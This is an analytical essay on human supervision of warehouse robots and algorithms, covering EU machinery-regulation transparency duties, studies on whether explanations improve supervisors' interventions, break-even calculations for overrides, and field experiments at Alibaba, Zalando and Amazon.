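The European Union's machinery regulation contains a duty that sounds like a right to an explanation. Point (g) of section 1.1.6 in Annex III refers to a machine communicating its planned actions comprehensibly to operators, "such as what it is going to do and why".

The duty is narrower than this phrase suggests. It is only one of the principles for reducing operators' fatigue and stress, as is the rule against monitoring that requires lengthy concentration. It applies only "where relevant", and only to machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that are designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy. It also concerns planned actions, so a machine that communicates its next move and the reason for it seems to comply even if nobody can find out why it made the previous one.

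Point (g) is least likely to apply where reasons are easiest to give. If a conventional planner makes robot 9 wait, its reasons are fairly easy to compute, but point (g) probably doesn't apply, because nothing in the planner evolves. If a learned policy makes the robot wait, point (g) may apply, but the manufacturer may be unable to give a faithful "why". The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether a model that stops learning before sale counts. It also doesn't explicitly require the reason given to be the true cause. A manufacturer might argue that a plausible message is comprehensible and reduces stress, though a false reason is hard to reconcile with communicating "why".

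A stronger requirement applies to autonomous mobile machines with a supervisory function, whether or not they learn. The supervisor must have a "complete and accurate view" of the machine's operation and movement, which is a duty of transparency in the terms used here. That view would include the fact that robot 9 has stopped, and arguably where it is going, but the requirement doesn't mention reasons for the robot's behaviour.

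Section 1.2.1 requires a one-year record of safety decisions by self-learning machines. It also requires every machine's control system to enable a log of "data generated in relation to an intervention" and of the safety software versions uploaded after sale. This log covers five years from each upload. Both records are "exclusively" for national authorities checking compliance.

In section 1.1.9, "intervention" refers to somebody altering a machine's software or the hardware that gives access to it. The five-year log lists interventions alongside software uploads, so it may record who changed the code but not who pressed stop or sent a robot to a safe position, although a supervisor might assume the word covers those actions. The one-year record covers only software that performs safety functions, so it would include a stop triggered by a self-learning person detector but not a wait at a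 reserved junction.

The word "exclusively" restricts what the required records are for. It doesn't appear to stop a site from keeping its own operating log, subject to the usual rules on monitoring workers. For robot 9, that log could include the reservation, the robots that had priority, the predicted waiting time and the message on the supervisor's screen. The display could use the same entry during the wait.

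## Do explanations help supervisors intervene well?

Robot 9 may be standing in its aisle because it is giving way, or because its scanner has mistaken a smear for an obstacle. An explanation is useful if it leads the supervisor to wait in the first case and intervene in the second. Useful explanations increase correct interventions and reduce mistaken ones and delays. Supervisors may like an explanation or say they trust the robot more, but neither shows that they intervene better.

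Only one of the experiments described here took place in a factory, and none took place in a warehouse. The others come from nuclear control rooms, drones, ships, radiology and a university robot laboratory.

### Accepting too much or too little

When a machine makes a decision that a person can override, there are four possible results.

| | Supervisor accepts the decision | Supervisor overrides it |
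|---|---|---|
| Machine is right | Correct: robot 9 gives way and the supervisor waits | Underreliance: the supervisor sends it on a needless detour |
| Machine is wrong | Overreliance: the supervisor waits while a smeared scanner blocks the aisle | Correct, if the new order is better: someone cleans the scanner |

A single accuracy figure can rise even when supervisors catch fewer errors. Suppose a fleet manager makes 100 decisions, of which 90 are right. Without explanations, a supervisor accepts 75 of the right ones and overrides 6 of the 10 wrong ones, so the supervisor handles 81 decisions correctly. With explanations, the supervisor accepts 88 of the right ones but overrides only 2 of the wrong ones, and so handles 90 correctly. Accuracy rises by nine points, but the number of errors that get through doubles from 4 to 8. The gain in accuracy is worth the additional errors if they only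 cause detours, but not if they can injure somebody.

We learn even less from ratings of trust. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people graphics that explain an AI model's output, with and without text written by a language model. One of the seven scenarios used a factory heat map. On five-point scales, the text raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points and their trust by 0.26. The researchers registered their plan in advance and found a gain in every scenario, so the effect is probably real. But the effect is on people's opinions, not on how often they caught the model's errors. If trust rises equally for right and wrong decisions, people will move from the right-hand column of the table to the left-hand one in both rows.

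Supervisors may accept fluent explanations too readily. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that people given long written explanations tend to believe plausible ones without checking their accuracy or logic. Its own hypothesis is that such explanations help when a person trusts the machine too little.

### Factory inspectors with heat maps

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations on people doing their usual work. At a Siemens factory in Switzerland, 48 workers each approved or rejected the same 200 circuit boards from photographs. Of these boards, 28 were defective. Every worker saw a picture of a faultless board and a quality score from an AI model. A randomly chosen group also saw a heat map showing where the model suspected a defect.

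The group with heat maps had a balanced accuracy of 96.3 percent, compared with 88.6 percent for the other group. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of good boards approved and the share of bad boards rejected. Both groups took about five seconds per board.

The researchers ran a similar experiment online with 113 American radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Heat maps raised their balanced accuracy from 79.1 to 83.8 percent. The two experiments had different results when the model was wrong.

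| Group | Accepted the model's correct results | Overruled its wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| Factory workers, score only | 93.5% | 86.4% |
| Factory workers, score and heat map | 98.6% | 96.9% |
| Radiologists, score only | 72.4% | 57.7% |
| Radiologists, score and heat map | 82.1% | 50.8% |

In the factory, heat maps mainly reduced underreliance, meaning that workers overruled fewer of the model's correct results. Judging by its accuracy figures, the model was wrong on about 5 of the 200 boards. On average, a worker with heat maps caught only about half an error more than a worker without them, but needlessly overruled about 3 correct results instead of 13. Without heat maps, workers missed about 5 of the 28 defects, while the model alone missed only 2, because they were approving boards that the model had correctly flagged. Since each worker saw only about five wrong results, the study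 gives only a rough measure of whether heat maps also help people catch a machine's mistakes.

With heat maps, the radiologists accepted 9.7 percentage points more of the model's correct results but overruled 6.9 points fewer of its wrong ones. The second difference may be chance, because the model was again wrong on only about five images. If both figures are accurate and both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the maps would help overall whenever the model is right more than 42 percent of the time. If accepting a wrong result is ten times as harmful as rejecting a correct one, the model would have to be right more than 88 percent of the time, and this one was right about 90 percent of the time.

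Whether the factory heat maps worked as explanations is also debatable. A low score doesn't show a worker where to look on a crowded circuit board, while the map marks a spot to compare with the same spot on the faultless board. A plain arrow to the suspected defect might have worked as well. The difference between locating a defect and explaining a result matters to anyone who wants to use heat maps as evidence of how a model reaches its results. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) reports that papers on industrial inspection overwhelmingly show that a map highlights the right region but don't test whether those pixels drive the model's result.

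Still, this is the best evidence available for factories. The workers averaged 13.8 years' experience, and the task was a copy of their real one. The main difference was that 14 percent of the boards were defective, far more than the workers would normally see. Inspectors may look harder when they expect more defects.

### Control rooms: one device or the whole plant

Inspecting a photograph requires a single decision, but a supervisor has to follow a process that keeps changing. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments on that kind of work, with licensed crews in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. The results apply to warehouses only by analogy, but the participants were professionals and the task was realistic.

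Two of the experiments dealt with component-level automation, such as a controller or an interlock. The crews could see what each automatic device was doing, in some cases right beside its symbol on the display. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), describes the benefits of this transparency as faster responses to upsets, better detection of abnormal readings and lower perceived complexity. In one of these experiments, operators rated their awareness higher when spoken messages covered both what had failed and why, but not when the messages covered only what had failed.

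In the remaining experiment, software ran the start-up of the whole plant and the crew had to step in if it was interrupted. Extra displays showed which step the software was carrying out, what it had already done and any alerts. Crews with these displays did no better at completing the start-up and reported no better awareness. They also detected fewer abnormal readings and checked the plant less often.

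One plausible reason is that the crews were watching the software instead of the plant. A warehouse supervisor could similarly follow the fleet manager's list of completed steps on a second screen and miss a leaning rack on the camera feed. But the experiment can't confirm that this was the reason, because it differed from the other two in more than one way. The software did far more of the work, and the information about it was on separate displays. Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution about extending the transparency principle to software that takes over whole procedures. A fleet manager is more like that kind of software than like a single valve controller.

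### A promising average from other fields

Van de Merwe and colleagues found 17 experiments that compared different amounts of transparency. Nine were military, mostly about drones and support for ground troops. None was set in a factory or warehouse, and the only one classed as robotics involved a simple robot on a track. Twelve tested people who were not experts in the task, often students. The samples ranged from 10 to 176 people.

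Explanations tended to help, especially where people judged the machine's proposals or supervised it with the power to step in. In one experiment, people who saw more of the machine's reasoning accepted more of its correct proposals and rejected more of its incorrect ones. A similar study also found more correct responses. Elsewhere, greater transparency made no difference to performance, and in one study it slowed people's responses to proposed plans.

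Some of the disagreement comes from how studies measure awareness. One study tested it by stopping the task and asking factual questions, and also had people rate their own awareness. Transparency improved the answers but not the ratings. A site that relied on a self-rating questionnaire would have concluded that its new display had no effect on awareness.

The displays also differ, even when they share a label. Eight of the 17 experiments used the three-level transparency model developed at the US Army Research Laboratory. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, note that researchers have put different information at the same level, sometimes within a single interface. They consider it premature to treat the model as validated. A display listed as "Level 2 transparency" on a vendor's data sheet will therefore not necessarily produce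 the results of any particular study.

More recent experiments fit the favorable trend. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues had 34 ship's navigators interpret information from a system that avoids collisions and groundings. *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, a dissertation that includes this work, reports effects on awareness and task performance but not on workload. The navigators were professionals, but interpreting the system's information is only part of a supervisor's job.

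### Explanations from several drones at once

Most warehouse supervisors deal with many machines, and several may need attention at once. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) studied this in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, using recordings of simulated multi-drone search missions. Seventy-eight online workers without drone experience each watched one of five clips of about 90 seconds, and seven people who flew or developed drones watched all five. Each clip froze after a drone explained its behavior, and viewers described what was happening.

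In two of the clips, one drone reported a person and another reported mist that wasn't there. One clip showed short labels beside the drones, such as the event and the drone's response to it. The other added boxes with details of the change in flight. Among the online workers, 64 percent understood both events and responses with the short labels, and 48 percent did with the detailed boxes. This is weak evidence, because 78 people were spread over five clips and the gap represents only a few of them.

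Viewers could understand what a drone was doing without noticing that it was wrong. In another clip, a drone tracked an object it had mistaken for a person. Of the online workers, 87.5 percent knew what the drone was doing. Yet five of the seven experienced viewers, who could see the video, accepted that a person was there.

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made people more inclined to accept the machine's errors. Their experiment does not establish this, because every viewer saw some kind of explanation. The five might have been just as ready to believe a drone that displayed only "tracking". The experiment does show that experience and an explanation together are not enough to keep people from believing a confident false report.

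### Why the results differ

Truss and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which explanations improved people's performance on average, but the effect seems to depend on the kind of explanation, the task and the user's expertise.

The most important factor is probably whether the explanation makes the answer easier to check. The circuit-board heat map let people compare one spot with a correct example instead of searching the whole board. A message such as "stopped for safety" gives robot 9's supervisor nothing to check, but with "Obstacle 0.4 meters ahead" next to a camera picture of bare floor, the supervisor can see at once that the smeared scanner is reporting an obstacle that isn't there.

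An explanation can help a supervisor intervene well only if it includes the information that reveals the machine's error. In the earlier example of a planner that ignored a truck's deadline, a correct account of which robots cross the junction first would only make the rack's wait look sensible. To notice the error, the supervisor would also need to see when the rack must arrive.

People also need time to check explanations. When a drone clip contained one event, more than 80 percent of the online workers looked at the video to verify the event, or said they wanted to. When a clip contained two events, one of them false, only about 20 percent reported looking at both drones' videos. The most common complaint was that things happened too fast. With more machines, a supervisor has less time to check each explanation and may just believe it.

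The factory heat maps helped novices almost as much as experienced workers. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the task with people recruited online, balanced accuracy rose by 6.3 points, compared with 7.7 for the factory workers. Spotting a difference between two pictures takes little background knowledge, but getting a robot out of trouble takes more. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices intervened early, while more experienced operators waited until the robot met an obstacle. Experts then guided it away from places where it would fail, whereas others often chose badly placed waypoints that caused detours. That experiment did not test explanations, but a novice who knows exactly why a robot has stopped could still send it the wrong way.

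A machine's track record also affects when people correct it. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to supervise a robot arm as it placed colored shapes in matching holes. Each person watched 64 attempts and could push the arm toward the right hole. The arm was on course to succeed 75 percent of the time for some people and 25 percent for others. People were more likely to withhold necessary corrections from the less reliable arm and to make unnecessary corrections to the more reliable one. The researchers had expected people to trust the more reliable arm too much and miss its mistakes.

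Fatigue may be part of the reason, since the bad arm needed 48 corrections by hand and the good one only 16. People also believed the arm was learning from them, so they may have given the better arm extra coaching. In either case, the same explanation could affect supervisors differently depending on how often the robot fails, so a test result from one robot may not hold for the next model.

### Is more information better?

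There is limited evidence for the usual objection to detailed explanations, which is that they overload people. Only two of the experiments reviewed by van de Merwe and colleagues found that greater transparency increased workload. The other studies that reported workload found no change or a reduction. In one of the two exceptions, people looked at the display for longer at a time. In the other, mainly ratings of physical effort rose, which the researchers attributed to the extra reading.

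But extra information can impair supervisors' performance even when their workload doesn't rise. In the drone study, median workload on a 100-point scale was 86.0 with short labels and 84.5 with detailed boxes, but fewer people understood the events with the boxes. The nuclear crews who had extra displays for the plant-wide software reported no more workload than the others, but detected fewer abnormal readings. People seem to have shifted their attention from something else to the explanation, without feeling busier. A site that asks its supervisors only whether a new display is tiring would miss this drop in performance.

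Laboratory tasks can also be too easy to reveal a difference. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), people guided a robot's arm by hand after it explained which part of a task it did not understand. The explanation had no clear effect on workload, but the work was light and there was no time pressure. The number of simultaneous events seems to affect workload more than the amount of text does. The drone clips with a single event had median workloads of 66.0 and 72.5, well below those for the clips in which one of two reports was false.

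Reading time can also push a busy supervisor into overload. Suppose a supervisor who is already occupied for 60 percent of an hour receives a written reason for each of 60 robot stops, and each reason takes eight seconds to read. Reading them all adds eight minutes and brings the total to about 73 percent, above the 70 percent level at which performance suffered in studies mentioned earlier. If six of the stops lasted longer than predicted, giving reasons only for those, as suggested earlier, would add 48 seconds.

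Another option is to let supervisors choose how much detail they see. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) tested this with people controlling uncrewed vehicles. More transparency made people more accurate in deciding when to use the automation's advice, but the researchers found no further gain from letting them choose the level. A button for more detail may still be convenient, but the designer has to choose a good default either way.

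### Testing an explanation on site

Because so much depends on the task, a warehouse would do better to test a display on its own supervisors than to rely on drone studies. It could replay recorded robot stops, some caused by known faults, to two randomly chosen groups. One group would see the current screen, and the other would see the same screen with explanations. The warehouse would record whether each person waited or intervened, which command they chose, and how long they took.

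The test needs about 80 wrong decisions by the machine per group, by a standard calculation, to distinguish reliably between supervisors who catch 60 percent of the robots' errors and those who catch 80 percent. It needs somewhat more if each person judges several, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. With ten supervisors in each group, each would have to judge at least eight of the machine's wrong decisions. If the machine is wrong once in 40 decisions, as in the Siemens experiment, that means judging about 320 stops each.

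The site could shorten the test by including more faults than normal, but supervisors would soon learn to expect them and look harder than they do on an ordinary night shift. A reasonable compromise is to use the shorter test to compare displays, then mix a few recorded faults into routine training to see how many of those faults supervisors catch when they don't expect any.

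## When a human override improves on the machine's decision

Supervisors who catch most of a machine's errors will also cancel some correct decisions. Whether their overrides help on balance depends on how often the overrides are right and how much harm each kind of mistake does. A needless stop usually does far less harm than a missed danger, but for routine decisions such as routes and grips, a wrong override and a missed error are closer in harm.

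### Why a needless stop is usually cheap

In the earlier example, stopping a zone of ten robots for ten minutes lost about 33 deliveries. If each delivery is worth $1, a needless stop costs $33. A stop is justified here if someone is in real danger. If one justified stop in 100 prevents an injury, and an injury costs $1 million, a justified stop saves $10,000 on average. Workers then do more good than harm even if only one stop in 300 is justified. If they halt the whole building each time and lose 333 deliveries, about one stop in 30 has to be justified to break even.

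Some needless stops do more harm than most, for example when a humanoid robot falls over or a halted vehicle blocks a fire door. But for most machines, a needless stop does so much less harm than a failure to stop that a site has little reason to question people about stops that turn out to be unnecessary.

Routine decisions are different because either the supervisor or the machine may be wrong, and both mistakes do similar harm. A supervisor who sends a robot on a detour may keep it out of a blocked aisle or add a minute to a good route.

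### The break-even share

The average gain from an override of a routine decision is:

average gain = share right × saving − share wrong × loss − time cost

The saving is what a right override gains, the loss is what a wrong one costs, and the time cost applies to both. Setting the average gain to zero gives the share of overrides that must be right:

break-even share = (loss + time cost) ÷ (saving + loss)

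Suppose a correct override saves $10, a wrong one loses $4, and each takes $0.50 of the supervisor's time. Overriding then breaks even when about 32 percent of overrides are correct (4.50 ÷ 14). Over 100 overrides, a supervisor who is right 40 times gains the site $110, and one who is right 25 times loses it $100.

The share of overrides that are right can be misleading if savings vary a lot. Someone who is right only 20 times in 100 still saves money overall if those 20 overrides save $40 each and the other 80 lose less than $10 each on average.

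A supervisor whose judgment stays the same can also go from helping to harming as the machine improves, because there are fewer errors left to catch. Suppose a supervisor overrides 80 percent of the machine's wrong decisions and 5 percent of its right ones. If the machine is wrong 30 times in 1,000, the supervisor makes 24 right overrides and about 48 wrong ones, so 33 percent are right, just above the break-even share. If an upgrade reduces the machine's errors to 10 in 1,000, the supervisor makes 8 right overrides and about 50 wrong ones, so only 14 percent are right, which is below the break-even share.

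A small chance of injury changes the answer much more. The table keeps the other figures and again values an injury at $1 million.

| Chance that a wrong override injures someone | Average loss from a wrong override | Share that must be right |
|---|---|---|
| None | $4 | 32% |
| 1 in 100,000 | $14 | 60% |
| 1 in 10,000 | $104 | 92% |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1,004 | 99% |

Hardly anyone could be right 99 percent of the time about doubtful cases, and a site would need hundreds of recorded overrides to find out whether someone was. The person at risk is also usually a floor worker who had no say in the decision. It is better to rule out such overrides altogether. The European Union's machinery regulation does this for autonomous mobile machines, since it requires their safety functions to stay active whatever the supervisor orders.

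The result reverses when the machine's own decision creates the danger. If a supervisor steers a robot away from a leaning rack that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of injuring someone, a correct override saves $1,010 and the break-even share falls below 1 percent. Supervisors should therefore have more freedom to make a machine more cautious than to make it less cautious.

### Packing boxes at Alibaba

The most useful warehouse evidence comes from the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, where software specifies which items workers should pack in which box, and in what order, to fill each box as fully as possible. In *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that workers departed from these instructions for 5.8 percent of packages. The departures increased packing time and reduced efficiency.

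The researchers distinguish two types of deviation. In an information deviation, the worker uses information the algorithm lacks to find a better solution. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) summarizes the study and reports that the algorithm did not account for whether items could fold or compress. A worker could therefore squeeze a padded jacket into a smaller box than the software recommended.

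In a complexity deviation, the worker is unable or unwilling to follow the instruction exactly. An order with many items or awkward shapes might fit the recommended box in only one arrangement, so the worker takes a larger box. The larger box uses more cardboard, and packing takes longer, presumably because workers often try the recommended box first and then start again.

Sun and colleagues trained a model to predict which orders workers were likely to move to a larger box. They then used a new algorithm to prescribe a larger box for those "targeted packages" from the start (Miller, 2020, *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*), rather than trying to make the workers obey the original instructions.

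The researchers tested the new algorithm by randomly assigning orders either to it or to the original one. Random assignment matters because complicated orders take longer to pack anyway. If the researchers had just compared packages whose boxes workers changed with packages whose boxes they kept, they could have blamed the change for a delay that the order caused. According to an earlier abstract (Van Mieghem, Sun and colleagues, 2022), the study covered 757 workers and 782,360 packages over two weeks in 2018.

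In the published paper, the rate of switching to a larger box fell from 29.5 to 23.8 percent for targeted packages (30.1 to 24.5 percent in the earlier abstract), and their average packing time fell by 4.5 percent. Packing time is the more informative result, because workers who already have a larger box have less reason to switch to one. Miller reports that the new algorithm could save Alibaba more than $2.6 million a year, because the savings from fewer delays outweigh the cost of extra cardboard. That figure comes from a business school's article about a prize for its own professor, and one of his co-authors worked for Alibaba.

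Workers' departures from the algorithm's instructions made packing slower on average. This doesn't prove that workers should follow instructions, because the researchers never tested a ban on departures. They reduced the delays by changing the algorithm to better match what workers were already doing. A ban might have left workers struggling with boxes they couldn't fill as prescribed, and it would have stopped them from using smaller boxes for jackets.

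The site can remedy complexity deviations by simplifying the instruction. For information deviations, it can add the missing fact, such as which items fold, to its data, and let workers keep deviating until it has done so.

### Experiments on prices and forecasts

Retailers have tested overrides of prices and demand forecasts more directly. These tests are only indirect evidence for warehouses, because a pricing mistake doesn't injure anyone and a pricing manager usually has more time to decide than a robot's supervisor.

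*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments at Zalando, a European online fashion retailer. An algorithm sets a discount for each product in each country. Category managers, who follow trends in one part of the range, can override it, but only by lowering the price further and applying the same discount in every country. The researchers randomly blocked some of these overrides and compared the results with those of overrides that went through.

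| | Smaller experiment | Larger experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Products and countries | About 33,000 products, 12 countries | About 650,000 products, 8 countries |
| Human price changes blocked | Only from the half that software predicted would do worst | All, whatever their predicted quality |
| Length | 15 days | 13 days |
| Effect on the affected products' prices | Up 30% | Up about 14% |
| Effect on their revenue | Down 60% | Down 38% |
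| Effect on their profit | Up 237% | No significant change |

The smaller experiment included only price changes that Zalando already expected to do badly, so it doesn't show that the company should stop its managers from changing prices altogether. The 237 percent is also relative to a profit that was probably small, since part of the sample would have lost money without the block.

In the larger experiment, the researchers split the managers' changes by predicted quality. Blocking the better half reduced profit, while blocking the worse half seemed to raise it, though not by a statistically significant amount. These results support filtering the changes rather than banning them. But managers often cut prices to clear surplus stock, and a two-week test may not capture the benefit of having less of it left at the end of the season.

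Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe similarly mixed results at a car-parts retailer, where merchants overrode 71 percent of a software tool's recommendations and profitability fell by 5.77 percent. Yet overrides raised profitability for products with growing sales, perhaps because the software had little past data on them, and lowered it for products in decline.

Evidence is mixed on whether people should step in more when the future is uncertain. *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and colleagues, 2023) reports a field experiment with about 1,888 products. People improved demand forecasts most when the forecasts were long-range and uncertainty was low, and least when the forecasts were short-range and uncertainty was high. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a short summary of research at another large retailer, reports that managers'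 overrides helped when past data was limited or uncertainty was high, but did harm when managers were under pressure from others or had the wrong incentives.

The studies may define uncertainty differently, and until someone reconciles them, "override when unsure" is a poor rule for a supervisor. The evidence, including the jackets at Alibaba, better supports overriding when the supervisor has information that the software lacks.

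### The case for limiting overrides

Amazon's own documents reportedly contain a strong case for limiting human overrides. In July 2026 Business Insider reported that Amazon was testing software to decide how many people each part of a warehouse needs and when to move them. According to a Chinese account of that report, IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), managers kept bypassing the recommendations and asked engineers to turn the software off. Some sites had more staff than they needed or hid working hours by editing time records. According to one planning document, good recommendations are not enough, because manual changes and old habits undermine even the best model. Another listed enforcement as the goal for 2026.

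Managers replied that the software lacked context. HuffPost's *Apágalo ahora y te lo explico*, a Spanish account of the same report, says they complained that it pulled staff out after a brief dip in packages, although the work could return minutes later, and that it ignored differences in what individual workers could do. Amazon disputed the report's premise. It said it was testing the software at a small number of American sites, managers still made the final decisions, and the complaints were isolated observations from an early stage.

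Both sides could be right about different overrides. A manager who keeps two extra people because a delayed truck is about to arrive has information that the software lacks. A manager who always keeps two extra people for comfort has no such information, and a colleague in the next area may need them more.

Amazon's documents also argue that nobody can measure an algorithm's accuracy unless people follow it. This is partly true. If managers change every doubtful recommendation, the company never sees how those recommendations would have turned out. But it could find out by enforcing only a random sample and comparing the results, much as Zalando did with prices.

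A stronger argument is that overrides can spoil a plan whose parts depend on each other. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show mathematically that mixing human and algorithmic decisions can do worse than either alone, even if people deviate only rarely. For example, fleet-management software might let robot 9's battery run low because it has reserved a charger for noon. If a supervisor gives that charger to another robot, robot 9 stops in an aisle. It would have kept running if it had charged early or if the supervisor had followed the plan.

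Their remedy is to plan for the overrides. Suppose the risky charging plan saves 10 minutes when the supervisor follows it and loses 30 when the supervisor overrides it, while early charging saves 6 minutes either way. The risky plan is better only if supervisors follow it more than 90 percent of the time. Below that, the software should recommend early charging, even though the risky plan would save more time if nobody overrode it.

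Limits on overrides also have drawbacks. A filter like Zalando's uses the company's predictions to judge the human decision. If the software has no data on a wet floor, it will predict that a detour around the floor wastes time, and the filter will block the override just when the supervisor has better information. The records may also omit harm that an override prevented. When a supervisor diverts a robot from a leaning rack and the rack stays up, the data shows only a late delivery. And supervisors who are no longer allowed to use their judgment will probably lose some of it, as Bainbridge warned.

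A site could reasonably limit one kind of override once it has good evidence that it usually fails. The site should leave supervisors a way around the limit, such as giving a reason or asking a colleague to confirm, and it should never limit stops.

### What an override log should contain

Most of these disagreements are ultimately about whether particular overrides were right. Nobody can determine that from a log that records only "supervisor canceled lift, 10:42". The table lists what a more useful log would contain.

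| Entry | What it helps to find out |
|---|---|
| The machine's decision, its alternatives and the results it predicted | What the person replaced |
| What was on the supervisor's screen | Whether a poor decision came from poor information |
| The order, the time and the supervisor's reason | Whether the person knew something the software didn't |
| The result, including damage found later | Whether the new order worked |
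| Similar decisions that the supervisor accepted | Which errors the supervisor missed |

Even a complete log can't show what would have happened without the override. If a supervisor cancels an arm's third attempt to lift a carton, nobody learns whether that attempt would have succeeded. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite theoretical work by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which even a rational person may overrule a good machine indefinitely, because overruling it keeps them from seeing evidence that it is good.

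When someone overrides a route, engineers can rerun the planner in a simulation without the override. This works well for traffic but not for anything the simulation leaves out, such as the wet floor.

Courts have a similar problem with bail. If a judge detains someone, nobody can observe how that person would have behaved on release. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed statistical methods to deal with this missing information and estimated that 90 percent of the judges they studied did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it. A warehouse could roughly compare its supervisors if calls reach them more or less at random. If one supervisor cancels twice as many lifts as another and no less damage follows, many of the extra cancellations were probably unnecessary.

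The most direct way to test overrides is to let the machine proceed anyway in a random sample of low-risk cases. If a site did this with 200 lifts of unbreakable goods that supervisors had tried to cancel, and 60 of the lifts failed, the supervisors would have been right 30 percent of the time, give or take about 6 points. The site couldn't tell from this whether the true share was above or below the 32 percent needed to break even.

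The recorded reasons could show when an override improves on the machine's decision. In 80 of the cases the supervisor had written "packaging torn", and 48 of those lifts (60 percent) failed. In the other 120 the reason was "looks doubtful", and only 12 (10 percent) failed. The site should keep letting supervisors cancel lifts of torn packages, and teach the vision system to recognize tears. It could ask supervisors not to cancel lifts that only look doubtful.

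Zalando's category managers did not know about the smaller experiment, but a warehouse shouldn't keep such a test secret, because a supervisor who believes a robot has turned away might send a technician into its path. The screen has to show immediately that the override has not taken effect, and the site should exclude from the test any case where the machine's original decision could hurt someone.

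A log also becomes less reliable when managers use it to rank people. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) describes how workers in Amazon's fulfillment centers "trick" the systems and metrics that track them. Supervisors whose bonus depends on a low override rate could do the same by letting doubtful machine decisions pass, or by giving "packaging torn" as the reason for every override because nobody questions it. The site would then be unable to tell from the log which overrides to keep.

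## Which tasks stay with people

Even highly automated sites leave some work to people. When a supervisor cancels a robot arm's third attempt to lift a torn carton, for example, someone has to repack the contents. Sites leave a task to people for one of four reasons: no machine can do it, a machine would cost too much, a machine would create an unacceptable risk, or a rule requires a person.

Better technology can remove the first reason, higher volumes or wages can remove the second, and better safeguards can remove the third. The fourth applies until someone changes the rule.

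### Five tasks

| Task | What machines can do | Why the rest stays with people |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged parcels | Detect many tears and divert the parcel | Mostly cost, because each repair is different |
| Leaking goods | Detect liquid on a belt and stop it | Inability to identify an unknown liquid, and cost |
| Jam clearance | Reverse or shake the belt | Cost, and risk where somebody may be reaching in |
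| Maintenance | Report wear and swap grippers | Mostly inability, because few machines are built for robots to repair |
| Release of a batch of medicine | Compare each test result with its limit | A rule |

Whether a machine "cannot" do a task depends on how many errors the site will accept. In 2018 Tesla gave up on a robot that placed fiberglass mats on battery packs because it often failed to pick them up. Engineers might have made it reliable with enough time and money, so inability is hard to separate from cost. In practice, if a supplier will quote a price for a machine and guarantee an error rate, the reason for keeping the task with people is cost.

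Cleaning up leaking goods can be dangerous because the liquid may be drain cleaner, and that risk is a reason to use a machine. People still do the job because a robot that could read the label, find the other wet parcels and clean the belt would be idle nearly all day. American rules on hazardous spills require training for workers who respond to them, but they don't require that a person do the cleaning.

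A belt that reverses by itself to clear a jam could drag in the hand of someone reaching for the carton. But clearing jams by hand is also dangerous, as the accident records described earlier show. Risk is a good reason to leave jams to people only if automatic clearing, even with a locked guard around the belt, would hurt more people than clearing by hand.

Maintenance stays with people partly because of machine design. Many robot arms can change their own grippers because engineers standardized the connection. But to replace a joint motor, a technician may have to reach past cables and free a stuck bolt. A designer could put the motor in a cartridge that another robot can slide out, but this would raise the price of every arm to automate a repair that each one seldom needs.

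Releasing a batch of medicine is the clearest example of a task that stays with people because of a rule. In the European Union, a "qualified person" must certify each batch before the manufacturer can release it for sale, and this would still be required even if software judged batches more accurately. Kettles are not subject to this rule, so their manufacturer can let software release them. The rule ensures that somebody with professional duties can refuse a batch and has to answer for the decision. It can't ensure that this person checks carefully, and someone who has approved 300 sound batches in a row may rely too much on the software's recommendation.

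### What an exception costs

Suppose a robot cycle costs 5 cents per item, a person would do the same work for 12 cents, and each exception adds 60 cents of human work. Automation is cheaper when:

robot cycle + exception rate × cost of an exception < manual work

With these figures, automation saves money if fewer than 11.7 percent of items become exceptions (7 ÷ 60). At a rate of 3 percent, the average item costs 6.8 cents. At 20 percent it costs 17 cents, and the site should leave the whole task to people. If an exception costs $2 because someone has to stop the cell and walk in, the limit falls to 3.5 percent. A site can use this calculation to decide whether to automate a task, whereas the earlier threshold for asking for help applies to a single pick.

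Once a task is automated, the next decision is whether to automate its exceptions too. A site that handles 10 million items a year and cuts its exception rate from 3 to 2 percent avoids 100,000 exceptions and saves $60,000 a year. The table shows how long a $500,000 software project takes to pay for itself, with and without $30,000 of new equipment at each site.

| Identical sites | Saving per year | Repayment, software only | Repayment with equipment |
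|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60,000 | 8.3 years | 8.8 years |
| 10 | $600,000 | 10 months | 16 months |
| 100 | $6 million | 1 month | 7 months |

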